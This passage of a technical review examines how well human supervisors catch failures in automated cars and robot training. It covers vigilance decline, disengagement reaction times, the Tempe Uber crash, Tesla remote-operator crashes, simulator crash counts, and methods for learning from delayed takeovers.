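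Attention also declines in more realistic studies, such as the 2018 simulator drive, which had a moving road scene and a recognisable hazard. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers on real roads in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* and found that performance on a detection task declined more when drivers used partial automation. A later paper by Greenlee's team, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024), states a similar result in its title. This difference between automated and manual driving suggests that dull laboratory tasks are not the whole explanation for the decline.

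Laboratory tasks may also make watching too easy by presenting critical signals too often. Grier (2003) notes that these signals typically make up 2% to 5% of events in laboratory research and may be rarer in practice. Mishler and Chen's participants saw a hazard about every 40 seconds, whereas someone watching a well-trained robot might wait half an hour for a failure. However, a robot supervisor has a stake in the result and may find the robot more interesting than a stream of passing cars.

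Hancock's argument applies to human gating even if he is right about the cause, because the supervisor has to keep watching a machine that mostly works. He wants designers to eliminate this kind of enforced monitoring. His criticism supports changing the supervisor's job rather than expecting people to do it well.

### Breaks and session length

Short breaks help people stay attentive during long watches. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. In another experiment, responses became faster again after an interruption at 40 minutes, and a longer interruption helped more.

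A brief task can also serve as a break. Mishler and Chen cite a study in which truck drivers in a simulator drove better when they had a brief spoken task every 15 minutes. In an air traffic control task, clicking on each aircraft as it entered the airspace prevented the decline. But continuous extra tasks that loaded people's memory made the decline worse. A robot supervisor might therefore benefit from an occasional question over a headset but not from writing a report during the watch.

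A supervisor can safely take a break only if the robot stops or a colleague takes over the watch. Robot training often includes natural pauses, such as when someone puts the blocks back after an attempt, and these may already provide some relief. A car on a long test drive has fewer such pauses.

Mishler and Chen's participants missed 4.4% of hazards on average over the whole 45 minutes, but only 2.3% in the first half. These figures suggest that if two supervisors rotated every 20 minutes or so, and time away from the screen fully restored their attention, they would miss about half as many failures as one person who watched throughout. The gain would be smaller if rest restored their attention only partly. Experiments that last less than an hour also provide little evidence about the sixth hour of a shift, when tiredness adds to the decline.

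Experiments with robots can run about as long as these driving studies. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), 11 students supervised an object-collecting robot for an hour while tracking targets on a second task. They rated their trust after each of the 60 trials, and the researchers used the data to model how people supervise. The robot succeeded by itself in 96% of easy trials and 75% of difficult ones, and it sometimes avoided failure by asking for help. Supervising it was therefore a different task from watching for a rare failure that comes without warning.

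The amount of training data does not show how long a supervisor watched. Kelly and colleagues report the size of each training round in labels, and Teegavarapu and colleagues report time steps. Wang and colleagues report that 64 block placements took an hour. To estimate the vigilance decrement in robot training, researchers would also need to know when each supervisor last had a break and which failures they missed. Takeover records alone cannot identify the missed failures, because a missed failure produces no takeover.

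## Records of human takeover in road tests of automated cars

Companies that test automated cars on public roads pay people to watch the software drive and take over when it goes wrong. The companies' reports form the largest body of records on people supervising an imperfect machine. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites an analysis of the California reports that covered 159,840 takeovers and 124 crashes. Unlike simulator participants, these supervisors faced real, unplanned hazards.

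### Reaction times in California

California requires companies to report each year how often control passed from the software to the driver, which the state calls a disengagement. Early reports also had to include the driver's response time, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). This was the time from when the car alerted the driver to a failure until the driver took manual control.

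Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact takeover times. Google's drivers took over in 0.83 s on average across 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's drivers in 0.84 s across 487.

Later analyses covered more companies. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, found an average reaction time of 0.85 s in reports up to November 2016. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi collected 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average reaction times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s. From these data, Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 s.

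Google and Mercedes-Benz had almost the same average takeover time, but the standard deviation was 0.53 s for Google and 0.90 s for Mercedes-Benz. If both sets of times followed log-normal distributions, about 4% of Google's takeovers and 8% of Mercedes-Benz's would have taken more than 2 s.

Volkswagen reported a reaction time of nearly four hours, which Banerjee and colleagues suspect is a mistake. One entry of that size would raise the mean of 1,143 takeovers by more than 12 s.

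### Why test drivers seem faster than people in simulators

The overall mean of 1.14 s is less than half the 2.72 s average from the simulator studies. Some of the difference is probably real. Google's test drivers had rigorous training, and Dixit and colleagues describe them as constantly alert and instructed to take over as often as they felt necessary. Uber told its operators to hover their hands over the steering wheel and one foot over the brake. Many simulator participants were busy with something else.

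The way companies recorded the times also makes drivers look faster. In California's records, reaction time starts at the alert, so it excludes the time a driver would need to notice a problem without one. The companies measured and reported the times themselves, and several gave only upper bounds, such as "less than 1 s". As in the simulator studies, the average excludes problems that drivers never noticed.

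Official reaction times are counted from the alert, so they leave out drivers who take over on their own initiative without one. These takeovers most resemble human gating, and they are common. Drivers initiated about half of the disengagements that Banerjee and colleagues counted for Mercedes-Benz and for Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. In the 2022 and 2023 reports, the share averaged 86%, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). The California averages therefore show how quickly trained drivers can respond to an alarm, but not how quickly they would notice a failure that triggers no alarm.

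A driver may take over quickly but still do it poorly. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator study of 40 drivers in which 69% of takeovers ended in an unintentional lane departure. Even so, all but one of the participants described their takeover as successful.

### Do drivers slow down as the software improves?

Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose as a company's cars covered more miles, with correlations of 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz. They attributed the rise to growing trust. Banerjee and colleagues found similar correlations in a longer set of reports and concluded that drivers become less alert as the software improves.

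The effect is weak, since correlations this small mean that mileage accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reaction times. It may also be unreliable. Favarò and colleagues, who also looked for effects of trust and experience, found correlations of −0.07 for Waymo and 0.30 for Mercedes-Benz, neither significant. But their tests used only 23 and 15 data points, so they could easily have missed a weak effect.

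The mileage is also recorded by company rather than by driver. A company that has driven 400,000 miles may have hired new drivers last month or moved its tests to different roads. Researchers would need to follow individual drivers to find out whether trust slows their reactions.

Dixit and colleagues also found that in months when the software handed over control more often per mile, drivers took over more often on their own initiative, with a correlation of 0.73. Drivers who had seen more failures may have trusted the car less, but a bad software version or a month on difficult roads would also increase both kinds of takeover.

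### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

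| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| about 6 s | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 s | The car leaves a curve at 72 km/h, 74 m from the point of impact |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an imminent collision but holds off braking for 1 s |
| about 1 s | The operator looks up |
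| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h |

The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact. According to a video service's records, her account was streaming a television show to her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down at the console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

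Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the car did not alert her, so the design depended on her noticing the problem herself. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within the software's braking limit after the pause, it sounded an alarm and slowed only gradually.

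The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to see the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It calculated that the car could have stopped in time if full braking had begun within 1.9 s of the car leaving the curve, or within 3.5 s of the first radar detection. An attentive driver might not have seen the pedestrian then, because drivers in a curve rarely look outside their lane.

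The takeover times in the simulator studies suggest how likely an attentive operator was to succeed. A supervisor who gets no request was estimated earlier to take 1.8 s on average. If takeover times are log-normal with a standard deviation of half the mean, this supervisor would miss a budget of 1.9 s about 36% of the time and a budget of 3.5 s about 5% of the time. The 1.9 s figure is cautious because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 s needed to stop from the time to impact, but a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. The formula for the arm and the shelf gives a budget of about 2.6 s, which the same supervisor would miss about 15% of the time. Even late braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

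The operator began to steer about a second after she looked up, which is close to the California averages, so her reaction time did not make her late. By California's definition, which counts from the alarm, her reaction time in the fatal crash was only 0.18 s, because the alarm sounded just before she took control. That is far shorter than the 3 s she had taken about 19 minutes earlier, when the car alerted her that it was disengaging and she took over without incident.

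### Who was watching the operator?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The video was already playing when the trip began, so the crash is not an example of attention fading over a long period of monitoring.

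The NTSB also blamed Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person had recorded events on a laptop. After the change, the operator had to record them on a tablet as well as watch the road. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the operator's workload and removed a safeguard.

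Uber had a camera pointed at each operator, but managers rarely checked the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

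Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the radar for these systems could interfere with Uber's own. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the warning sounded 2.5 s before impact and the brakes engaged 1.4 s before. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

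When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, added a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds, and left the factory systems on.

### Crashes after a person takes over

Some supervisors take over before a collision and crash anyway. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo car that had decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took control as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle changing lanes hit the car from behind. The NTSB report describes another case, in which an Uber operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. Both drivers acted in time to avoid the first danger but had little room to recover safely.

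More recent crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. TechSpot reports that Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with a safety monitor in the car who has a kill switch. Tesla must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Tesla at first withheld the crash descriptions as confidential business information but released all 17 in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Electrek judged that the automated system was not to blame for most of the crashes.

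In two of the crashes, a remote operator had taken control after a request for help. ArenaEV reports that one operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h) in July 2025, and another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph (14 km/h) in January 2026. Both cars carried a safety monitor and no passengers, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*. The monitor in the first car reported minor injuries.

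A third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. The car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help to get out, and a remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump, as described in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

These descriptions come from Tesla's filings, not a regulator's findings, but they suggest that slow takeover was not the problem, because the remote operators were already in control. In Houston, the car was stationary, so the operator had time to study the route before moving. In Austin, the operators needed enough warning to stop. With the illustrative values used earlier, a total delay of 0.8 s and braking at 5 m/s², they would have needed about 4 m at 8 mph and 5 m at 9 mph. Whether they could have stopped depends on when the obstacle became visible on their screens and on the delay in the video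 and control links.

The safety monitors might have stopped the cars with the kill switch, but they would have had to decide first that the remote operator was making a mistake. Someone who has just asked an expert for help has reason to trust that expert, much as the test-track drivers trusted their car.

In November 2026, the commentator Motorhead counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). Motorhead argues that these interventions cast doubt on Tesla's claim that its cars need no human driver within their service area. But an intervention that appears in a crash report did not necessarily cause the crash.

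Remote operators matter more in cars that nobody on board can steer. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the vehicles meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry is not a finding that they are unsafe.

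### Takeovers that never happened

California keeps separate databases of disengagements and accidents, as *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* explains. If a driver misses a dangerous mistake by the car and the car happens to avoid a crash, the event may appear in neither. The Tempe operator had looked down for 26.5 s on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. Investigators found this lapse only because the crash led them to analyse the video.

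The share of necessary takeovers that come in time is

S / (S + C + M),

where S is the number of necessary takeovers made in time, C the number of crashes that a timely takeover would have prevented, and M the number of missed takeovers that did not lead to a crash. Companies report crashes, but M is usually unknown. S is also hard to extract from the disengagement reports, because drivers often take over as a precaution. The US Department of Transportation found that only 4% of the 2022 and 2023 reports gave distinct descriptions of what had happened.

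Google's first report allows a rough estimate for the most serious cases. The company reported 69 takeovers that its drivers had made for safety reasons, and found in simulation that 13 of these cases would have ended in a collision without the takeover. Missing a takeover of this kind results in a crash, so M is zero. Google's cars were not at fault in any crash during the same period, which suggests that the drivers succeeded in all 13 cases.

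Thirteen successes are too few to show that the drivers were highly reliable. Drivers who missed one in five such situations on average would still have had about a 5% chance of catching all 13. The estimate also relies on Google's own simulations. In February 2016, soon after the reporting period, a Google car that was still driving itself sideswiped a vehicle it had wrongly expected to give way.

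The number of takeovers per mile is an even less reliable measure of supervision. It falls when the software improves, but also when drivers stop paying attention, because a driver who is watching television will report fewer problems. Banerjee and colleagues found that disengagements per mile fell steeply as companies drove more miles, and better software probably explains most of the decline.

NHTSA warns that federal crash data can include several reports of the same crash and that companies do not have to say how many vehicles they operate. Five crashes involving remote operators could be many or few, depending on how often these operators take control.

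The California reports also provide little evidence on whether drivers took over early enough to teach the software the right behaviour. They give the time from the alert to the driver's response, but a useful correction may have been possible several seconds before the alert. To find these moments, and the mistakes that drivers missed, researchers would have to review entire drives, including those without a crash or a takeover.

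## Unsafe events reported in human-gated robot training

Papers on robot learning mostly report how well the finished policy performs, and give much less detail about what went wrong while a person was supervising the training. A few describe takeovers that came too late or count crashes during training, mainly in simulators.

### Late takeovers in simulated traffic

Zhu and colleagues had human experts supervise a learner in highway-env, a two-dimensional traffic simulator. The learner had to drive along a four-lane highway, cross a roundabout or turn left across traffic. To make the driving harder, the researchers raised the speed limit and maximum acceleration and added vehicles.

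On multiple occasions, the expert did not react in time. In other cases, the expert saw the learner slowly making a mistake and may have waited to see whether it would recover. Sometimes the expert took control but could no longer prevent a crash.

Zhu and colleagues do not report how often any of this happened, although they collected the data to work it out. The experts rated how late each intervention was:

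| Rating | State of the learner at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation |
| 2 | It has made a significant mistake, for example one that will lead to a crash within 10 steps |
| 3 | It will crash or leave the road without immediate action |
| 4 | It has already crashed, or the expert cannot prevent the run from ending |

There were about 4,000 interventions, more than half of them on the highway. A sample of about 4,000 is enough to estimate a 10% rate of late takeovers to within about one percentage point.

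The share of 4s alone would not show how often people are late by accident, because the researchers gave the experts a target level of lateness for each run. They raised the target as the learner improved, to imitate a supervisor growing more trusting. But they kept both the target and the expert's own rating, so they could count the 4s in runs with a target of 1. Even some of those might not be the expert's fault, because the simulated cars at the intersection sometimes crashed into each other and blocked the road.

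### Crash counts in MetaDrive

MetaDrive is a driving simulator with randomly generated roads, traffic and obstacles. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) used it to test HACO, a method that learns from takeovers and penalises the learner for needing them. One person supervised each run with their hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take control. A run lasted about 50 minutes, or 30,000 time steps, and the person was in control for 28% of them. The car had 30 collisions per run on average, or one every 100 seconds.

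Li and colleagues compare this with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error without a supervisor. The unsupervised cars had between 1,840 and 24,340 collisions, but they trained for a million steps. Per 1,000 steps, they had between 1.8 and 24 collisions, compared with 1.0 for the supervised car. Much of the difference in the totals is therefore due to the supervised car's shorter training. The rates slightly favor the unsupervised cars, because they had far longer to improve, while the supervised car was in the early stages of learning for most of its run.

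The same paper reports 38 collisions for HG-DAgger and 77 for another method that learns from takeovers, each over 50,000 steps. Each figure comes from a single run with one person, so the ranking could easily change with another supervisor.

### How the controls affected the number of crashes

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) compares HACO with a newer method, proxy value propagation, using three control devices. The supervisors were five students with driving licences who had practised with every device. Each run lasted 40,000 steps, a little over an hour of simulated driving. The total collision cost during training was:

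| Control device | HACO | Proxy value propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 42 | 12 |
| Gamepad | 55 | 21 |
| Keyboard | 130 | 77 |

With proxy value propagation, the safety cost was about six times as high when people used a keyboard as when they used a steering wheel. Each press of an arrow key changed the steering or acceleration by a small increment, so a large swerve probably took longer on the keyboard.

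The low figure for the wheel during training is more likely to come from what the supervisors could do with their controls than from a safer learner. When the finished policies drove alone, the one trained with the wheel had a collision cost of 1.54 per episode, compared with 0.90 for the one trained with the keyboard.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much cost the supervisors prevented. An episode takes about 300 steps, so a training run contains about 130 episodes. Over that many episodes, the finished wheel-trained policy would have had a cost of about 200 on its own, compared with 12 under supervision. The keyboard-trained policy would have had a cost of about 120, compared with 77 under supervision. The supervisors probably prevented more than this, because a half-trained policy is likely to be worse than a finished one. But the results come from few runs, and the test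 roads differed from the training roads.

### Why a crash count is not a count of late takeovers

The paper describes the collision cost as the number of crashes, but the definition in its appendix counts every time step in which the car is in a collision. At ten steps per second, a car that scraped along an obstacle for one second would add 10 to the cost.

People also crash when they drive without a learner. In the keyboard results, a person driving alone had a cost of 39 in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 per 1,000, compared with 1.9 per 1,000 for supervised training with proxy value propagation. Some of the crashes during training may therefore have happened while the person was in control, either because they took over too late to recover or because they drove badly. The published totals do not separate these crashes from those in which nobody took over.

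*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* also offers a proof that supervision limits unwanted behaviour. Its main step is

chance of an undesired action at each step ≤ κ + εψ,

where κ is the chance that the learner does something undesired and the supervisor does not intervene, ε is the chance that the supervisor's own action is undesired, and ψ is the share of steps for which the supervisor is in control. The proof assumes that κ is small, and the experiments do not measure it.

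Slow reactions raise κ even when no crash occurs. A supervisor with a delay of 0.8 s lets eight bad actions through before each takeover, so with 100 takeovers in 40,000 steps, κ would be at least 2%. The bound limits the number of bad actions, not crashes. Eight bad actions may be harmless on an empty road but may use up the time budget in front of a parked car.

Participants found learners that chose their actions partly at random particularly hard to supervise. They reported that these learners swung back and forth, and that they struggled to respond when one suddenly drove towards the side of the road. The researchers removed randomness from their own method, partly because it tired the supervisors.

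The supervisors in these experiments were also rested and often in control. Sessions lasted no more than an hour, followed by at least three hours of rest. With proxy value propagation, people controlled 19% to 37% of steps, depending on the device. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), another MetaDrive study, the person overrode the learner in about 26% of steps during 65 minutes of training. The crash counts therefore show little about how a supervisor would perform after watching a competent learner for half an hour without touching the controls.

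Newer MetaDrive studies vary in what they report. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) uses the total collision cost during training as one of its main measures. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) plots the cost over training but leaves it out of its table comparing methods.

### What badly timed takeovers taught the learner

Li and colleagues noticed that people's takeovers did not coincide with the learner's mistakes. The learner might already have been correcting itself when the person intervened, so a penalty at that moment would punish the right action.

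In one run, they gave the learner the same penalty for every takeover. The trained policy stayed at the starting point and completed no routes. In their standard version, which completed 83% of its routes, the penalty depends on how much the learner's action differs from the person's, so a learner that is already steering the right way receives almost none. They tried the fixed penalty only once, but the result suggests that poorly timed takeovers can spoil training even when the supervisor keeps the car safe.

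People typically rescued the car by slowing it down, and the trained policy learned from this to drive slowly and often give way at intersections. A supervisor who took over earlier might have been able to steer around the problem at normal speed, which would have given the policy a more useful example.

### Checking every action before it happens

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) largely avoided the problem of reaction time by slowing down three Atari games so that a person could check each action and replace a catastrophic one before it took effect. In the terms used earlier, T was close to zero, so the supervisor only had to recognise the last state from which the learner could still avoid harm.

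Two of the researchers supervised the learner for about four and a half hours per game. A program called the Blocker then learned to imitate their decisions and supervised the learner for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

The researchers chose catastrophes that a single late correction could prevent. In Pong, the learner's paddle was not allowed to enter a zone at the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, the learner was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. With supervision, there were no catastrophes in either game, compared with more than 10,000 in each without it. The result would not carry over if the catastrophe were losing a point in Pong, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle.

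In Road Runner, the learner was not supposed to die on the first level. Supervision reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The remaining deaths are better evidence about the Blocker than about the human supervisors, because the humans checked only about 20,000 frames and the Blocker checked many millions.

The human supervisors also made mistakes, even with most of a second for each frame. An early Blocker for Road Runner failed after 16 million frames, when the learner discovered that it could die in a corner of the screen and replay the level for extra points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the human decisions and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

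Checking every action also takes a lot of time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

total time = time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

In Pong, a person needed 0.8 s per frame, the learner attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. Collecting them required about 4.4 hours. Once the learner had improved, it attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken about 110 days.

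The supervisor had to keep watching at that point because the learner still attempted a catastrophe about once every 100 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and the randomness in its choice of actions. They concluded that the learner kept forgetting why it should avoid the forbidden zone. A long run without mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a policy still in training is safe.

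Few robots could run slowly enough for this kind of supervision. At 0.8 s per action, a MetaDrive car would run at an eighth of its normal speed, and an arm that takes 50 commands per second at a fortieth. An arm might still be able to stack blocks that slowly, but a car could not drive that slowly in real traffic.

### Physical robots and their other protections

Physical robots usually have protections besides the supervisor. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms for 1 to 2.5 hours on tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. An operator could take over with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held device for moving the arm in three dimensions. Luo and colleagues describe the operator's corrections as crucial for learning but rely on the arm's low-level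 controller to keep training safe.

For tasks that involve contact, they used an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target position. If an object blocks the arm, the force is roughly

force = stiffness × distance between the target and the arm.

The software also limits how far ahead of the arm the target can move, which limits the force. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a limit of 1 cm (both illustrative values), the arm would press with about 10 N, roughly the weight of one kilogram. It would press no harder after ten seconds than after one, so a supervisor's slow reaction would make little difference to the damage. This protection suits assembly better than fast movements, for which the policy commanded forces directly to accelerate the arm.

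Takeovers matter more when nothing else can prevent the harm. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm scoop rice from one bowl into another. The operator watched the arm and pressed a trigger on a VR controller to take over when the rice was about to spill. A force limit cannot prevent a spill, so preventing one depended on the operator.

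Ingelhag and colleagues collected 40 takeovers over two rounds and showed that these takeovers improved the policy. They did not count how often the operator took over too late to keep the rice from spilling onto the table. Their software could help determine this, because it continuously stores recent camera images and saves those from just before each takeover. Someone could mark in these images when a spill first became likely.

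In one of Zhai and colleagues' tests of finished policies, the robot puts a beaker of liquid into a refrigerator. They count an attempt as a failure if the robot drops the beaker or spills any liquid, even if it then picks the beaker up and finishes the task. Applying the same rule during training would give a simple count of unsafe events.

A program might find some of these events automatically, though a person would still have to check the results. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to judge from video whether a robot is making progress or undoing it. Its average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the true cases above the others, was 96% for steps forward but only 39% for steps backward. The best of the other models they tested reached 22% for steps backward.

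If nothing breaks during training, the supervisor may not be the reason. If a robot makes 100 dangerous movements, the supervisor might stop all of them, or stop only 20 while a force limit makes the other 80 harmless. The training record would show no damage in either case. Kelly and colleagues' road test has a similar problem because it used a separate safety driver.

The reports differ widely in what they count:

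| Study | Task and speed | Supervisor | Unsafe events during training | Other protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Simulated traffic, faster and denser than usual | Human experts | Late takeovers described but not counted | Simulation only |
| Li and colleagues | MetaDrive, 10 steps per second | One person per run, hands on a wheel | 30 collisions in 30,000 steps | Simulation only |
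| *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* | MetaDrive, 10 steps per second | Five students, three control devices | Collision cost of 12 to 77 in 40,000 steps | Simulation only |
| Saunders and colleagues | Atari games, about 0.8 s per frame | Two of the researchers, then a program | None in two games, 1 death per 10,000 frames in the third | Supervisor checked actions before they took effect |
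| Ingelhag and colleagues | Real arm scooping rice, about 14 s per demonstrated scoop | Operator with a VR controller | Spills and late takeovers not counted | None described |

None of the five studies reports what share of necessary takeovers came too late.

### What researchers would need to record

To measure that share, researchers would need to record the following for every training session:

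- When each problem first became visible. Someone can mark this afterwards on the video, ideally without knowing when the supervisor took over.
- When the supervisor noticed the problem (using the separate key suggested earlier), when they first touched the controls and when the robot began to respond.
- The last moment at which a takeover could still have prevented harm. In a simulator, researchers can replay the run with earlier and later takeovers. On a physical robot, they can estimate it from speed and distance.
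- What happened after each takeover, including any contact, spill or damage, and whether the learner or the supervisor was in control at the time.
- Harmful events and near misses in which nobody took over.
- Every time a force limit, workspace boundary or emergency stop came into action, and whether this happened before or after the takeover.
- How long the supervisor had been watching, when they last had a break, how many robots they were watching and which controls they used.

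Researchers could estimate how many near misses the supervisor overlooked by reviewing a random sample of the video segments without takeovers.

Researchers would also need many more takeovers than a typical experiment provides. Even if all 40 takeovers in the rice experiment had come in time, the true rate of late takeovers could still have been as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 takeovers with none late. Several laboratories could pool their records to reach that number, but only if they used the same definition of "late" and had similar robots, tasks and supervisors.

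## Simulations in which the takeover is deliberately delayed

Researchers can use simulations to measure how much a late takeover harms learning. They make a simulated supervisor respond late by a chosen amount, keep everything else the same, and compare the trained policy with one trained under a faster supervisor. Training records cannot provide this comparison because they do not show how the same training would have gone with a faster supervisor.

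### What a late correction leaves out

Suppose a car drifts to the left and the supervisor takes over once it is a metre off its line. HG-DAgger records the steering from then on. On the way back, the car passes through the positions it drifted through, so they appear in the training data, but only with the car already pointing towards its line. The learner gets no example of what to do when it is half a metre off and still drifting outwards. It may learn to keep drifting until it is a metre off and only then swerve back.

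Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) analysed this weakness mathematically in *Expert Intervention Learning*. A policy trained only on corrections can copy the expert's recoveries almost as well as possible and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

They also saw this problem on a physical one-tenth scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger needed 223 samples of human control to stop colliding, while their own method needed 311. But after 24 rounds of training, HG-DAgger's policy still weaved, and its steering was about 1.6 times as jerky as their method's and 1.9 times as jerky as the human's. The person tried to take over as consistently as possible, so the problem can occur even when the supervisor isn't slow. Longer delays would probably make it worse, because the recoveries would start from more extreme positions.

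### Equal amounts of data with different delays

Zhu and colleagues measured how delayed takeover affects HG-DAgger, using a simulated humanoid robot. The humanoid is too complex for a person to control, so a well-trained policy served as the expert. At each step, a program squared the difference between the learner's action and the expert's. When the total over a recent window exceeded a threshold, the expert took over. Raising the threshold delayed the takeover.

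HG-DAgger was then trained on each of three datasets of the same size. Its average reward was 4165 with low delay, 3714 with average delay and 3343 with high delay, and runs ended early about three times as often with high delay as with low. Since the amount of data was the same, the 20% loss of reward from low to high delay must come from what the corrections contained.

In this experiment, the simulated expert delayed takeover by tolerating accumulated error. A single large error triggered a takeover at once, whereas a person needs time to react even to a large error. The simulated expert is therefore more like a supervisor who waits until things look bad than one who reacts slowly.

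### Discounting the actions before a takeover

If the mistake comes before the takeover, the learner can also learn from its own actions just before the takeover. Spencer and colleagues, who first published this idea in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad and the earlier steps as good enough. They trained the learner to avoid the bad steps as well as to copy the corrections. They chose 15 steps to match the car's planning horizon, about 3 m, and considered human reaction time much shorter than this window.

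Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, based the window on the supervisor's reaction time instead. Their system, Sirius, trains robot arms on a mixture of demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own actions. The operator took an average of about 2 s, or roughly 15 robot actions, to react to a mistake, so Sirius gives the 15 actions before each takeover a weight of zero. When the researchers treated these actions like any other robot actions, the success rate fell on both simulated tasks.

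A window as long as the average delay does not cover the slow responses. If delays follow a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2 s and a standard deviation of 1 s, about 41% of takeovers come more than 2 s after the mistake, and the learner still copies the first part of those mistakes. Covering 95% of takeovers would require a window of about 29 actions. Liu and colleagues had only one operator per task, and another operator might need a different window.

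A longer window includes more harmless actions. In Sirius these are only lost as examples, but Spencer and colleagues' method counts them as bad. When Zhu and colleagues tried that method on data with delayed takeovers, labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, apparently because those steps included both good and bad actions. They settled on a version in which only steps more than 30 before a takeover counted as good.

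Even this version crashed or left the road in every run on a simulated highway, while HG-DAgger, which ignores the window, did so in 85% of runs. It did slightly better than HG-DAgger on a roundabout and at an intersection. Spencer and colleagues had expected a badly chosen window to do no worse than HG-DAgger, but the highway result suggests that treating the wrong actions as mistakes can lead to worse driving than ignoring the window.

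### Filling in the missing corrections

Another approach reconstructs what the supervisor would have done during the delay. An early method by Bi and colleagues backtracks from the takeover and interpolates the supervisor's corrections into the steps before it. Its learner also predicts sub-goals, such as a point further along the road, and a second part of the policy computes how to reach them. A sub-goal changes more slowly than a steering command, so a small timing error should do less harm.

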